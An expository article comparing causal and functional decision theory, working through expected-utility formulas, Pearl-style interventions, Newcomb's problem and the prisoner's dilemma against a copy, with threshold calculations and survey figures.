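# Predicting an agent's decision procedure: where functional and causal decision theory disagree

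## What functional and causal decision theory tell an agent to do

Causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are two accounts of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will come of her options. Under CDT, the rational act is the one with the best expected effects. FDT, the newer theory, starts from the agent's decision procedure, which is the function from her beliefs, goals and observations to a choice. The rational act is then the output of that procedure that would have the best results wherever the output matters. When she is deciding whether to take an umbrella, the rational act is usually the same under both theories. It can differ when somebody has predicted her choice and acted on the prediction, or when a copy of her is making the same choice in another room.

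FDT grew out of discussions on LessWrong, an online forum. Wei Dai posted a forerunner there on 13 August 2009, which *Timeline of decision theory* identifies as an early form of what became known as updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, proposed that an agent should represent its decision as the output of an abstract computation that things other than its brain might also carry out. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's, and they credit philosophers such as Wolfgang Spohn and David Gauthier with related ideas. In the same year, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set out the theory's formulas and defended it at length. Levinstein and Soares (2020) later presented the case to philosophers in *The Journal of Philosophy*, also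 under the title *Cheating Death in Damascus*. According to the critical post *On Functional Decision Theory*, the main intuition behind FDT is that a pattern of behaviour is rational to the extent that it is good for the agent.

### Expected utility

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose that the chance of rain is 0.3, that a soaking costs the agent 10 units of utility, and that carrying an umbrella costs her 1:

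- Carry it: 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (−1) = −1
- Leave it: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3

She should carry it. In general form, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the sum is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\cdot U(o_j)$$

Here *a* is an act, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ are the possible outcomes, *U*(*o*ⱼ) is the utility of outcome *o*ⱼ, and *x* is everything the agent has observed. The hooked arrow means "would lead to". The *P* term is the probability of *o*ⱼ in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does *a* after observing *x*.

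Causal and functional decision theorists both accept this sum. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, proved in 1999 that an agent whose preferences and conditional beliefs satisfy certain axioms will want to maximise a sum of this form, but his theorem doesn't specify how she should interpret the hooked arrow. Yudkowsky and Soares use that freedom in FDT, which they present as differing from CDT only in which hypothetical scenarios the agent should consider.

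An agent can easily consider the wrong hypotheticals. Suppose she can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Anyone who heard that she had taken the $1 would guess that she had a good reason, such as a man nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. Taking the $1 is therefore a sign of a good outcome, but if she took it with no such buyer around, she would be $99 worse off than if she had taken the $100. Evidential decision theory (EDT) says that the rational act is the one that would be the best news to learn one had done, so its adherents read the hooked arrow as ordinary conditional probability. Causal and functional theorists both say that the agent should ask what would happen if she took the bill, rather than what her taking it would indicate.

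### Changing the act

Answering that question requires a way to change one thing in a model while leaving the right other things alone. The usual tool comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and a small diagram shows how it works. The diagram has three variables, with an arrow from RAIN to WET (whether the pavement is wet) and another from WET to SLIPPERY. Each arrow points from cause to effect. The chance of rain is still 0.3, rain always wets the pavement, and a sprinkler wets it on one dry day in ten.

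A wet pavement is evidence that it has rained. The pavement is wet with probability 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, so the probability that it has rained, given that the pavement is wet, is 0.3 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.81. Now suppose someone decides by a coin toss to wet the pavement with a hose. The pavement is just as wet and slippery, but the probability that it has rained is still 0.3.

The second case requires an intervention, which sets one variable to a value and recomputes only the variables downstream of it, meaning those reachable by following arrows forwards. Pearl writes this as do(WET = yes). One can picture it as cutting every arrow into WET and then working out the consequences as usual. SLIPPERY changes because it is downstream of WET, while RAIN keeps its value.

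A CDT agent treats her own act in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares write her rule as

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x) = \underset{a \in A}{\mathrm{argmax}}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\right)$$

*P* is the set of probabilities she gives to the variables in her model, *G* is the diagram of causal arrows between them, *x* is what she has observed, and *A* is the set of acts open to her. "Argmax" means "the member of *A* that maximizes", and what it maximizes is 𝔼, the expected value, of *V*, the utility of the outcome. The vertical bar means "given", and it is followed by an intervention that sets the variable ACT to *a* and the fact that the variable OBS, her observation, has the value *x*. In words, she takes what she has seen as settled, imagines her body doing each act in turn, works out the effects, and picks the act with the best expected result.

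Her causal future is everything her physical act can affect, which in the diagram is whatever lies downstream of ACT. CDT leaves the probability of everything else unchanged, however closely it correlates with what she does. This does not depend on using Pearl's diagrams. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that any version of CDT gives the same verdicts on their cases as long as it treats the same things as causally independent of the act.

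### Dependence without causation

Functional decision theorists think that this rule ignores some correlations that an agent should take into account. In their example, two calculators on opposite sides of the world both compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection subjunctive dependence. It holds between two systems when their behaviour depends on the output of the same function, whether or not either affects the other.

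The second calculator would still show 7336 if aliens on the far side of the universe had built it after discovering arithmetic for themselves. The agreement therefore doesn't depend on a common cause, such as the history that calculators on Earth largely share.

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper gives a more exact argument for the same conclusion. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer knows the complete physical state of both machines, but she hasn't done the multiplication. She knows only that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she gives each a probability of one half. If only physical causes connected the two screens, her remaining uncertainty about one would be independent of her remaining uncertainty about the other, and she would have to give a probability of one quarter to each of the four combinations of readings. But both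 machines are doing the same multiplication, so she should give one half to both screens showing 669186, one half to both showing 669168, and practically nothing to a mismatch. To get these probabilities from a diagram, Yudkowsky adds a variable for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. He says that this variable describes the observer's uncertainty, and that he doesn't suppose a number exists somewhere in space and acts on the machines.

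A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. The argument shows that a good model of what one may infer includes a variable for the output of a computation. It does not show that an agent should treat that variable as hers to set when the computation is her own decision, and the two theories disagree about this further claim.

Two more examples from Yudkowsky and Soares show how subjunctive dependence relates to causal dependence and how it differs from coincidence. In the first, a scribe in Paris copies down a calculator's output. What she writes depends causally on the calculator. It also depends subjunctively on it, because she would have written something else if the output had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. In the second, the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink. If the scribe had bought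 a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colours match by coincidence, and neither a CDT agent nor an FDT agent should give such a match any weight.

Subjunctive dependence can also vary in strength. A cosmic ray might change a digit on one calculator and make the two screens differ, but that risk only weakens the connection between them. The connection is also weaker, but still present, when a person predicts another's choice from a rough idea of how she thinks. How rough the idea can be before the connection disappears is unsolved, and Soares and Levinstein concede that there is not yet a full theory of when two different procedures are similar enough to count.

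### Changing the output of the procedure

An FDT agent uses Pearl's operation too, but on a different variable. Her rule, again from Yudkowsky and Soares, is

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) = \underset{a \in A}{\mathrm{argmax}}\;\; \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a\right)\right)$$

Most of the symbols mean what they meant before, but the diagram *G* now has arrows for logical and mathematical dependence as well as for causation. On the left, FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the choice that the procedure returns. On the right, the same expression with its inputs underlined names a variable in the agent's model that stands for FDT's output given those beliefs, that diagram and that observation. For each *a*, the agent imagines the procedure returning *a*, follows the arrows to everything that depends on that output, and works out how well things would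 go. She then returns the best *a*.

The definition looks circular because the model contains a variable whose name refers to the model, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is harmless. The agent can have a variable for the output of her procedure without yet knowing its value, just as she can have one for 6288 + 1048 before doing the sum. A 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

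The two formulas differ in what the agent changes, a difference Soares and Levinstein sum up with the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." A CDT agent changes ACT, a fact about what her body does, whereas an FDT agent changes the output of the procedure that controls her body, and with it the behaviour of anything else that runs or models the same procedure.

The formulas also differ in how they use what the agent has seen. The CDT formula conditions on OBS = *x*, so the agent discards every possibility in which she would have seen something else. The FDT formula does not condition on *x* and includes it only as an input to the procedure. The procedure is like a table with a row for each thing the agent might see. She uses her observation to identify the row she is filling in now, but her calculation still includes the cases in which another row would have applied. In this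 respect FDT resembles Dai's theory, which has no explicit step of updating on evidence. The difference matters when, for instance, a forecaster has worked out what the agent would do on seeing *x* before deciding whether to let her see it.

FDT is a theory about which acts to choose, not about which decision procedure to have. An FDT agent asks what would follow if the procedure she is using reached a different conclusion, rather than if she replaced it with another. She uses these hypothetical scenarios only to compare options. She does not believe that her choice sends a signal into the past, and she can accept that causes come before effects.

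FDT's formula rests on weaker foundations than CDT's, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. Pearl has explained in detail how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the non-causal arrows that an FDT agent needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. A separate difficulty is that the agent must imagine a fixed function returning an output that it does not in fact return.

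### Where the two can disagree

In the diagram for the umbrella case, PROCEDURE has an arrow to ACT, and ACT has an arrow to PAYOFF. The procedure affects the agent's payoff only through her act, since the rain doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision. Setting ACT to "carry" therefore has the same consequences as setting PROCEDURE to "carry". Both theories give −1 for carrying the umbrella and −3 for leaving it.

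We can now add a variable PREDICTION, with an arrow from PROCEDURE to PREDICTION and another from PREDICTION to PAYOFF. A CDT agent intervenes on ACT, which cuts the arrow from PROCEDURE to ACT and leaves PREDICTION unchanged. An FDT agent intervenes on PROCEDURE, so ACT and PREDICTION change together. The following cases illustrate the resulting thesis that CDT and FDT can disagree only where a payoff depends on the agent's decision procedure by a route other than her act.

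The extra route makes disagreement possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose that a neighbour who knows exactly how the agent thinks forecast this morning whether she would take her umbrella, and that he left a gift worth 5 units of utility in her letterbox if he forecast that she would not. A CDT agent gives some probability *p* to the gift already being there. Carrying the umbrella is worth −1 + 5*p* to her and leaving it is worth −3 + 5*p*, so she carries it whatever *p* is. An FDT agent treats the gift as depending on her choice, so carrying is worth −1 and leaving is worth −3 + 5 = 2, and she leaves the umbrella at home. If the gift were worth only 1 unit, leaving would be worth −2, and both agents would carry their umbrellas even though the extra route is still there. In Newcomb's problem, the best-known case of this kind, the forecaster may have left something worth a thousand times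 what the act itself can add.

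## Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought up the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asked readers to imagine a being that has often predicted their choices and, as far as they know, has never got one wrong. The being has also predicted what many other people did in the situation the readers now face.

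In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before she arrived, a predictor forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in box B if he forecast one-boxing and left it empty if he forecast two-boxing. He has since gone away, and nobody can change what the boxes contain. The agent knows all of this except what he forecast.

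Nozick wrote only that the forecast is almost certainly correct. Yudkowsky and Soares make the predictor 99% accurate. If we assume that this accuracy is the same for both choices, then on average 99 of every 100 people who take one box find the million, compared with one of every 100 who take both.

Further conditions rule out easy answers. Martin Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, includes a restatement by Nozick in which the predictor also leaves box B empty if he predicts that the agent will choose at random. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Radford Neal (2026), sets out other conditions. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent has plenty of time to think after he has filled the boxes, and she may change her mind. She cares only about the money, and she plays only once,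 so a reputation for one-boxing would gain her nothing. She knows nothing about herself that should make her think he is more or less accurate in her case than in others.

### What each choice is worth

Let each dollar count as one unit of utility. A CDT agent intervenes on ACT, and the contents of box B are not downstream of ACT. The probability that the box is full therefore has the same value, *p*, in both of her hypothetical scenarios:

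- One-box: *p* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 1,000,000*p*
- Two-box: *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes.

An FDT agent intervenes on PROCEDURE, and both her act and the prediction are downstream of that. When she imagines her procedure returning "one-box", the probability that box B is full is 0.99. When she imagines it returning "two-box", the probability is 0.01:

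- One-box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two-box: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990 = 11,000

She takes only box B. An EDT agent does the same, because the probabilities of a full box given each choice are also 0.99 and 0.01. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing in their calculation for EDT, but a 99% chance of a million is worth $990,000.)

The CDT agent did not need a value for *p*, but she can work one out. If *q* is her probability that she will take one box, then *p* = 0.99*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*). Once she has finished deliberating, she knows that she will take both boxes, so *q* is close to zero and *p* is about 0.01. Both agents then value two-boxing at about $11,000. They disagree only about one-boxing, which the CDT agent values at $10,000 and the FDT agent at $990,000.

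The FDT agent can also predict her own choice. She is almost certain that she will take one box, so she is about 99% sure that box B is full. One objection is that she should then take both boxes and expect $991,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she can consider two-boxing only by imagining that her procedure returns "two-box", and in that scenario the predictor has probably left the box empty. They compare this to asking what else in mathematics would be different if Fermat's last theorem were false. Her confidence that the box is full depends on her procedure returning "one-box", so she cannot keep that confidence while imagining that it returns "two-box".

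### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose that the predictor's accuracy is *r* instead of 0.99. Under FDT, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*r*. Two-boxing is worth 1,000*r* + 1,001,000(1 − *r*), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*r*. One-boxing is better when 2,000,000*r* is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when

$$r > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1{,}000}{2 \times 1{,}000{,}000} = 0.5005$$

A predictor who does barely better than a coin toss is therefore accurate enough, if his accuracy comes from a model of the agent's decision procedure and not, say, from statistics about people like her. Many of Gardner's readers calculated the same threshold from expected values.

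The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the sure $1,000. In general, the threshold is 1/2 + (sure gain)/(2 × prize). In the umbrella case of the previous section, leaving the umbrella at home lowered the agent's utility by 2 units, and the gift was worth 5. The threshold there is 1/2 + 2/10 = 0.7, so an FDT agent would carry her umbrella if her neighbour's forecasts were only 60% accurate. If the gift were worth 1 unit, the threshold would be 1.5, which no predictor can reach.

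The figure of 0.5005 also assumes that the thousandth dollar is worth as much as the millionth. Someone who urgently needs $1,000 for an operation might give utility 0.9 to having $1,000, 1 to having $1,000,000 or slightly more, and 0 to having nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is *r*, one-boxing is worth *r* to her and two-boxing is worth 0.9*r* + (1 − *r*), so under FDT she should one-box only if *r* is above about 0.91. William Riker, a political scientist who wrote to Gardner, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in how they value money. Nozick answered that two people who make all the same choices between ordinary gambles may still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

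A predictor's overall success rate can also mislead. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes and that the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. He is right 99% of the time, but he always leaves box B empty, and an FDT agent who knew this would take both boxes. She would one-box only if the probability of a full box were more than 0.001 higher when she one-boxes than when she two-boxes, because a thousandth of $1,000,000 is $1,000. Neal discusses an older argument by the philosopher Isaac Levi that a high overall success rate leaves the problem without a definite solution. Neal responds by requiring the same accuracy for both choices, as we have done here.

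The predictor's accuracy does not change a CDT agent's verdict. It affects her estimate of *p*, which is *rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) for a predictor of accuracy *r*, but a change in *p* changes the value of both options by the same amount. Two-boxing therefore stays $1,000 ahead even if *r* is 1. Neal quotes the causal theorist David Lewis as insisting that the agent must use her unconditional probabilities for such facts, not the probabilities she would have on learning what she had done.

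### The dominance argument

The case for two-boxing can be made without any probabilities. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some, with each state held fixed as the options are compared. Here the states are a full box B and an empty one:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |

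Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column. As Nozick said in Gardner's column, people who accept this argument expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think that taking both boxes is best.

One reader, the physicist Mohan Kalelkar, doubted that there are two definite states to compare. He suggested that box B might be like an electron in a two-slit experiment, neither full nor empty until someone opens it. Nozick replied with a version in which the far side of box B is transparent and an onlooker has been looking into it for a week before the agent chooses. The onlooker knows whether the million is there, and his presence does not seem to change what the agent should do.

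The argument is stronger if the onlooker is a friend who wants the agent to leave with as much money as possible. Whether he sees a million dollars or an empty box, he hopes she will take both boxes, because she will then leave with $1,000 more than if she took one. The agent can work this out without any signal from him, so if she takes only one box, she knowingly does the opposite of what a better-informed friend wants.

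Many of the letter writers objected that dominance reasoning requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts. A full box is far more probable if the agent one-boxes, so the states in the table's columns are not independent of the act. We can instead divide the possibilities by whether the predictor is right. If he is right, one-boxing brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing brings $1,000. If he is wrong, one-boxing brings nothing and two-boxing brings $1,001,000. These states are independent of the act, since his accuracy is the same either way, but neither option dominates.

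Nozick had considered this restriction in his 1969 essay and rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and if S is his father, the man will die of it too. T did not carry the gene. According to a well-confirmed theory, anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency towards scholarly behaviour, which neither T nor the man's mother had. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he is going to die young. Choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is his father. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for this reason, since the man's choice cannot change who his father is. But the states (S is his father, or T is) are not probabilistically independent of his choice, so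 the restriction would forbid dominance reasoning. Nozick concluded that what matters is whether the act influences the states, and in Newcomb's problem taking a box does not influence what is already inside it.

### The reply from functional decision theory

An FDT agent in the man's position would go to graduate school too. Who his father is doesn't depend on the output of his decision procedure, so he would assign the disease the same probability whichever career he considered. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and conclude that an FDT agent smokes if she enjoys it.

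Nozick's example therefore counts against EDT but not against FDT. He had challenged one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from such cases. Functional decision theorists answer that the predictor modelled the agent's decision procedure, which a gene or a lesion does not do. Nozick also warned that nobody can settle a hard case just by pointing to a similar clear one, since the feature that makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently.

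This explains why an FDT agent treats the cases differently, but it doesn't answer the dominance argument based on the table. Yudkowsky and Soares object to holding the prediction fixed while the choice varies. To do that, the agent must imagine her body acting differently while her decision procedure returns the same output. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. In their view, the dominance argument only restates CDT's way of imagining alternatives and gives no separate reason to accept it.

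Which option dominates depends on how the agent imagines the alternatives. If she holds fixed how the prediction depends on her decision procedure, instead of the prediction itself, switching from one box to two makes her worse off, so one-boxing dominates. If she compares the options by conditional probability, as an EDT agent does, refusing to smoke "dominates" smoking in the lesion case. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance cannot be a neutral test between theories.

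Their answer shows that dominance is not neutral between the two theories. It would beg the question as a proof that one-boxing is right, since the functional version of dominance presupposes FDT just as the ordinary version presupposes CDT. To decide between the theories, Yudkowsky and Soares compare how much utility agents actually achieve. Causal theorists reject that measure here because, they argue, the predictor rewards irrationality.

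The calculator comparison is weaker than the rest of the reply. We can easily imagine a faulty calculator showing 3159 while the true sum is still 7336, and a CDT agent can likewise think of her hypothetical act as something her body does despite her procedure. The FDT agent has to imagine a fixed function returning an output that it does not return, which is stranger. Ordinary speech also favours the causal theorist. When a one-boxer opens box B and finds the million, most people would say that she would have had $1,000 more if she had also taken box A. An FDT agent must either deny this or say that it is the wrong kind of "would have" for making decisions. The causal theorist must accept an awkward consequence too, since she values one-boxing at $10,000 although 99% of one-boxers leave with a million.

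The friend behind the box illustrates CDT's assumption, and his advice depends on it, because he compares the two acts with the contents fixed. A functional decision theorist can agree that the friend would hope for two-boxing, but add that if one-boxers and two-boxers are equally common, 99% of the people he sees facing a full box will leave the $1,000 behind. If the friend told the agent what he saw, the agent would in effect face the transparent-box version of the problem, in which an FDT agent still takes only box B when she sees that it is full.

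### Why the choice need not affect the past

An FDT agent can treat the contents of box B as depending on a choice she has yet to make without believing in backward causation. Her diagram has no arrow from ACT to PREDICTION. The predictor worked out what her decision procedure would return, and she later ran that procedure herself. As with the two calculators, the results match without either causing the other.

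Backward causation would remove the disagreement between the theories. If the agent's act could affect the earlier prediction, it could also affect the contents of box B, and a CDT agent would take one box too. Neal points out that Nozick explicitly sets such influence aside in his essay.

Newcomb thought that a variant of his problem would be particularly hard for believers in backward causation. The predictor writes a whole number on a slip of paper in box B, choosing a prime if and only if he forecasts one-boxing, and the agent gets the million only if the number is prime. Believers would seem to have to explain how a choice could make a number prime. Nozick answered for them that the choice would affect which number the predictor wrote, not whether that number is prime. An FDT agent can say that the number depends on the output of her procedure, without supposing that her act influenced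 it. She too holds fixed which numbers are prime, although she does vary one mathematical fact, the output of her own procedure.

An agent can have some causal influence over what is in the box if she acts before the prediction. Some letter writers told Gardner that if the predictor made his forecast after they had started thinking about the problem, they would try to settle on one box before he made it, and a few hoped to switch to both at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they gave the predictor too little credit. But the first part of their plan, settling on one box early, is sound by causal standards. A CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to one-box before the prediction, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. After the prediction, she sees no reason to leave the $1,000.

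### How people divide

In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 professional philosophers who answered the question about Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards two-boxing, and 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing. Most of the others gave no preference or some other answer. Another 714 respondents skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it. Two-boxing had a much larger lead among the 48 respondents who specialised in decision theory, at 73% to 21%.

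Opinion had changed little since the first survey in 2009, when 292 philosophers favoured two boxes and 198 favoured one. Among those who took a side, the share of two-boxers fell from 60% to 56% in 2020, when the survey drew on a wider range of departments.

Of the first 148 *Scientific American* readers who wrote to Gardner, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Five proposed some form of cheating, and 17 thought the set-up was impossible or contradictory. The novelist Isaac Asimov wrote that he would take both boxes as a vote for free will, although he expected box B to be empty.

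Laypeople's preference for one box may not be robust. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two studies. A majority favored one-boxing in the first and two-boxing in the second. The paper suggests that the results differ because the second study controlled better for belief in backward causation. If so, some people take one box because they think their choice can affect whether the money is there, which is a reason a causal decision theorist would accept.

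These figures do not measure support for FDT, because PhilPapers asked philosophers how many boxes they would take, and evidential decision theorists also take one. The large majority among specialists does not show which answer is correct either. Better arguments may have persuaded the specialists, or people who already found causal reasoning compelling may have been more likely to take up the subject.

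## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Causal and functional decision theorists can disagree even when nobody makes a prediction, as long as the same decision procedure runs twice and each run affects the other's payoff. The usual example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her copy. According to Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the dilemma in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it in the first article on the subject.

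In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must either cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs, in which a dollar again counts as one unit of utility, are as follows, and her twin's mirror them:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
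| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent intervenes on ACT, and her twin's choice is not downstream of that. She gives some probability *p* to her twin's cooperating, and *p* is the same in both of her hypothetical scenarios:

- Cooperate: 1,000,000*p*
- Defect: 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

She defects. Her twin reasons in the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

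An FDT agent intervenes on PROCEDURE, which is running in both rooms. If it returns "cooperate", both twins cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it returns "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, because her own cooperation would be evidence that her twin cooperates.

A last-minute switch to defecting would gain her nothing, because her twin would make the same switch. She doesn't cooperate out of kindness. She would defect against a machine that always cooperates, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what her procedure returns.

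### Lewis's argument

The CDT agent's two values are the ones she calculated in Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma simply is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each player. To bring this out, he retold it so that a player defects by taking $1,000 from a transparent box. If she leaves the $1,000, the other player receives $1,000,000. The parts then match as follows:

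| Newcomb's problem | The dilemma, for one player |
|---|---|
| She can take $1,000 or leave it. | She can take $1,000 or leave it. |
| She may also get $1,000,000, but nothing she does now affects whether she will. | She may also get $1,000,000, but nothing she does now affects whether she will. |
| She gets the million if and only if the predictor forecast that she would leave the $1,000. | She gets the million if and only if the other player leaves the other $1,000. |

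Only the last row differs, so Lewis had to show that another player's choice can replace a forecast. He did this by removing inessential features of the predictor one at a time. The forecast need not come before the agent's choice, since an early forecast is just one way to ensure that she can't affect it. Nobody has to form a belief about what she will do, either. A computer could run a process whose result would justify a forecast, then signal a machine to put the money in the box.

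Lewis thought the best process of this kind was simulation, which means making a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of her situation, and seeing whether it takes the $1,000. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus, and it might be a rather poor likeness. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

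If Lewis is right, anyone who takes one box because the predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a player who is similar enough to her. Lewis himself thought it rational to take both boxes and to defect, no matter how similar the players were or how sure they were of making the same choice.

José Luis Bermúdez objected that the dilemma is by definition a strategic problem, in which neither player knows what the other will choose. In his view, this conflicts with the link between choice and prediction that Newcomb's problem requires. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis and calls the objection unsound, while Neal considers it a dispute about words. Neal seems right, because the twins still have to choose whatever we call their game, and causal and functional theorists still advise them differently.

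With Lewis's payoffs, defecting gains $1,000 whatever the other player does, but the gain isn't constant in every prisoner's dilemma. In another common version, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting then gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so no single sum in the transparent box could represent the gain. Defecting still dominates, but the players' choices must match more reliably than with Lewis's payoffs before an FDT agent will cooperate.

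### How probable a match must be

Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs to one player:

- *R*, the reward, is what she gets if both cooperate.
- *P*, the punishment, is what she gets if both defect.
- *T*, the temptation, is what she gets if she defects and the other cooperates.
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, is what she gets if she cooperates and the other defects.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Let *m* be the probability that the other player's choice matches hers, whichever choice she makes. If the match comes from a shared decision procedure, her options under FDT are worth:

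- Cooperate: *mR* + (1 − *m*)*S*
- Defect: *mP* + (1 − *m*)*T*

Cooperating is better when *m*(*R* − *P*) is greater than (1 − *m*)(*T* − *S*). In words, what she gains by cooperating when the choices match, weighted by its probability, must exceed what she loses by cooperating when they don't. Solving for *m* gives

$$m > \frac{T-S}{R-P+T-S}$$

For the twins' payoffs, the threshold is 1,001,000 ÷ (999,000 + 1,001,000) = 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 5 ÷ (2 + 5) = 5/7, or about 0.71. Lewis also calculated 0.5005, but as the threshold for an evidential theorist to cooperate. That figure applies to an FDT agent only to the extent that the players' choices match because they share a decision procedure.

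The threshold is always above one half, because *T* − *S* is greater than *R* − *P*. An FDT agent therefore defects against someone whose choices match hers only half the time. The threshold is also always below 1, because *R* is greater than *P*, so she cooperates with a perfect copy. A CDT agent has no such threshold and defects even if *m* is 1.

The probability of a match may also depend on which choice she makes. Lewis allows for this by averaging the two probabilities, and with his payoffs only the average matters. Neal gives an example from Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, an average of 55%. One-boxing then has an expected value of $200,000 and two-boxing $101,000, yet a one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind while believing that the other box is probably empty. Neal doubts that every evidential theorist would take only one box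 in this case, though he thinks people would be more willing to cooperate in the corresponding prisoner's dilemma.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, whether a player should cooperate depends on the probability of a match if she cooperates, *m*₁, and the probability if she defects, *m*₂, not just on their average. Cooperating is better when 3*m*₁ + 4*m*₂ is greater than 5. If she is sure that a defector would meet a defector, she should cooperate when *m*₁ is above 1/3. If she is sure instead that a cooperator would meet a cooperator, she should cooperate when *m*₂ is above 1/2.

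### How alike the players must be

An exact duplicate in an identical room is the easiest case for FDT. Leslie (1991) imagined having such a double in the other half of the universe. He wrote that if he wanted a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone at one here, because his double would throw one too. He called this "quasi-causing" the other throw. He admitted that it was not true causation, but thought it just as good for getting things done, and he criticised Lewis for resisting the force of his own argument. Lewis could reply that someone who is certain of a match may still ask what would happen if she alone chose differently.

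FDT requires only that the two players run the same procedure on the same relevant inputs, as two calculators of different makes can do the same sum. The players need not be physical duplicates, and even physical duplicates may choose differently if one notices something the other doesn't. Humans have no exact duplicates to play against, but computer programs such as language models do.

Suppose next that the other player has studied the same decision theory. The agent thinks that with probability *f* this player decides by the agent's own procedure, and otherwise decides in some unrelated way. With the twins' payoffs, an FDT agent cooperates if *f* is above 0.001. Cooperating gains her $999,000 if they share a procedure and loses her $1,000 if they don't. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she needs a much higher *f*, and how high depends on what the unrelated players do:

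- If they all defect, *f* must be above 1/3.
- If half of them cooperate, *f* must be above 3/7, or about 0.43.
- If they all cooperate, *f* must be above 1/2.

The middle figure corresponds to the earlier threshold of 5/7, because the choices also match half the time when the procedures are unrelated.

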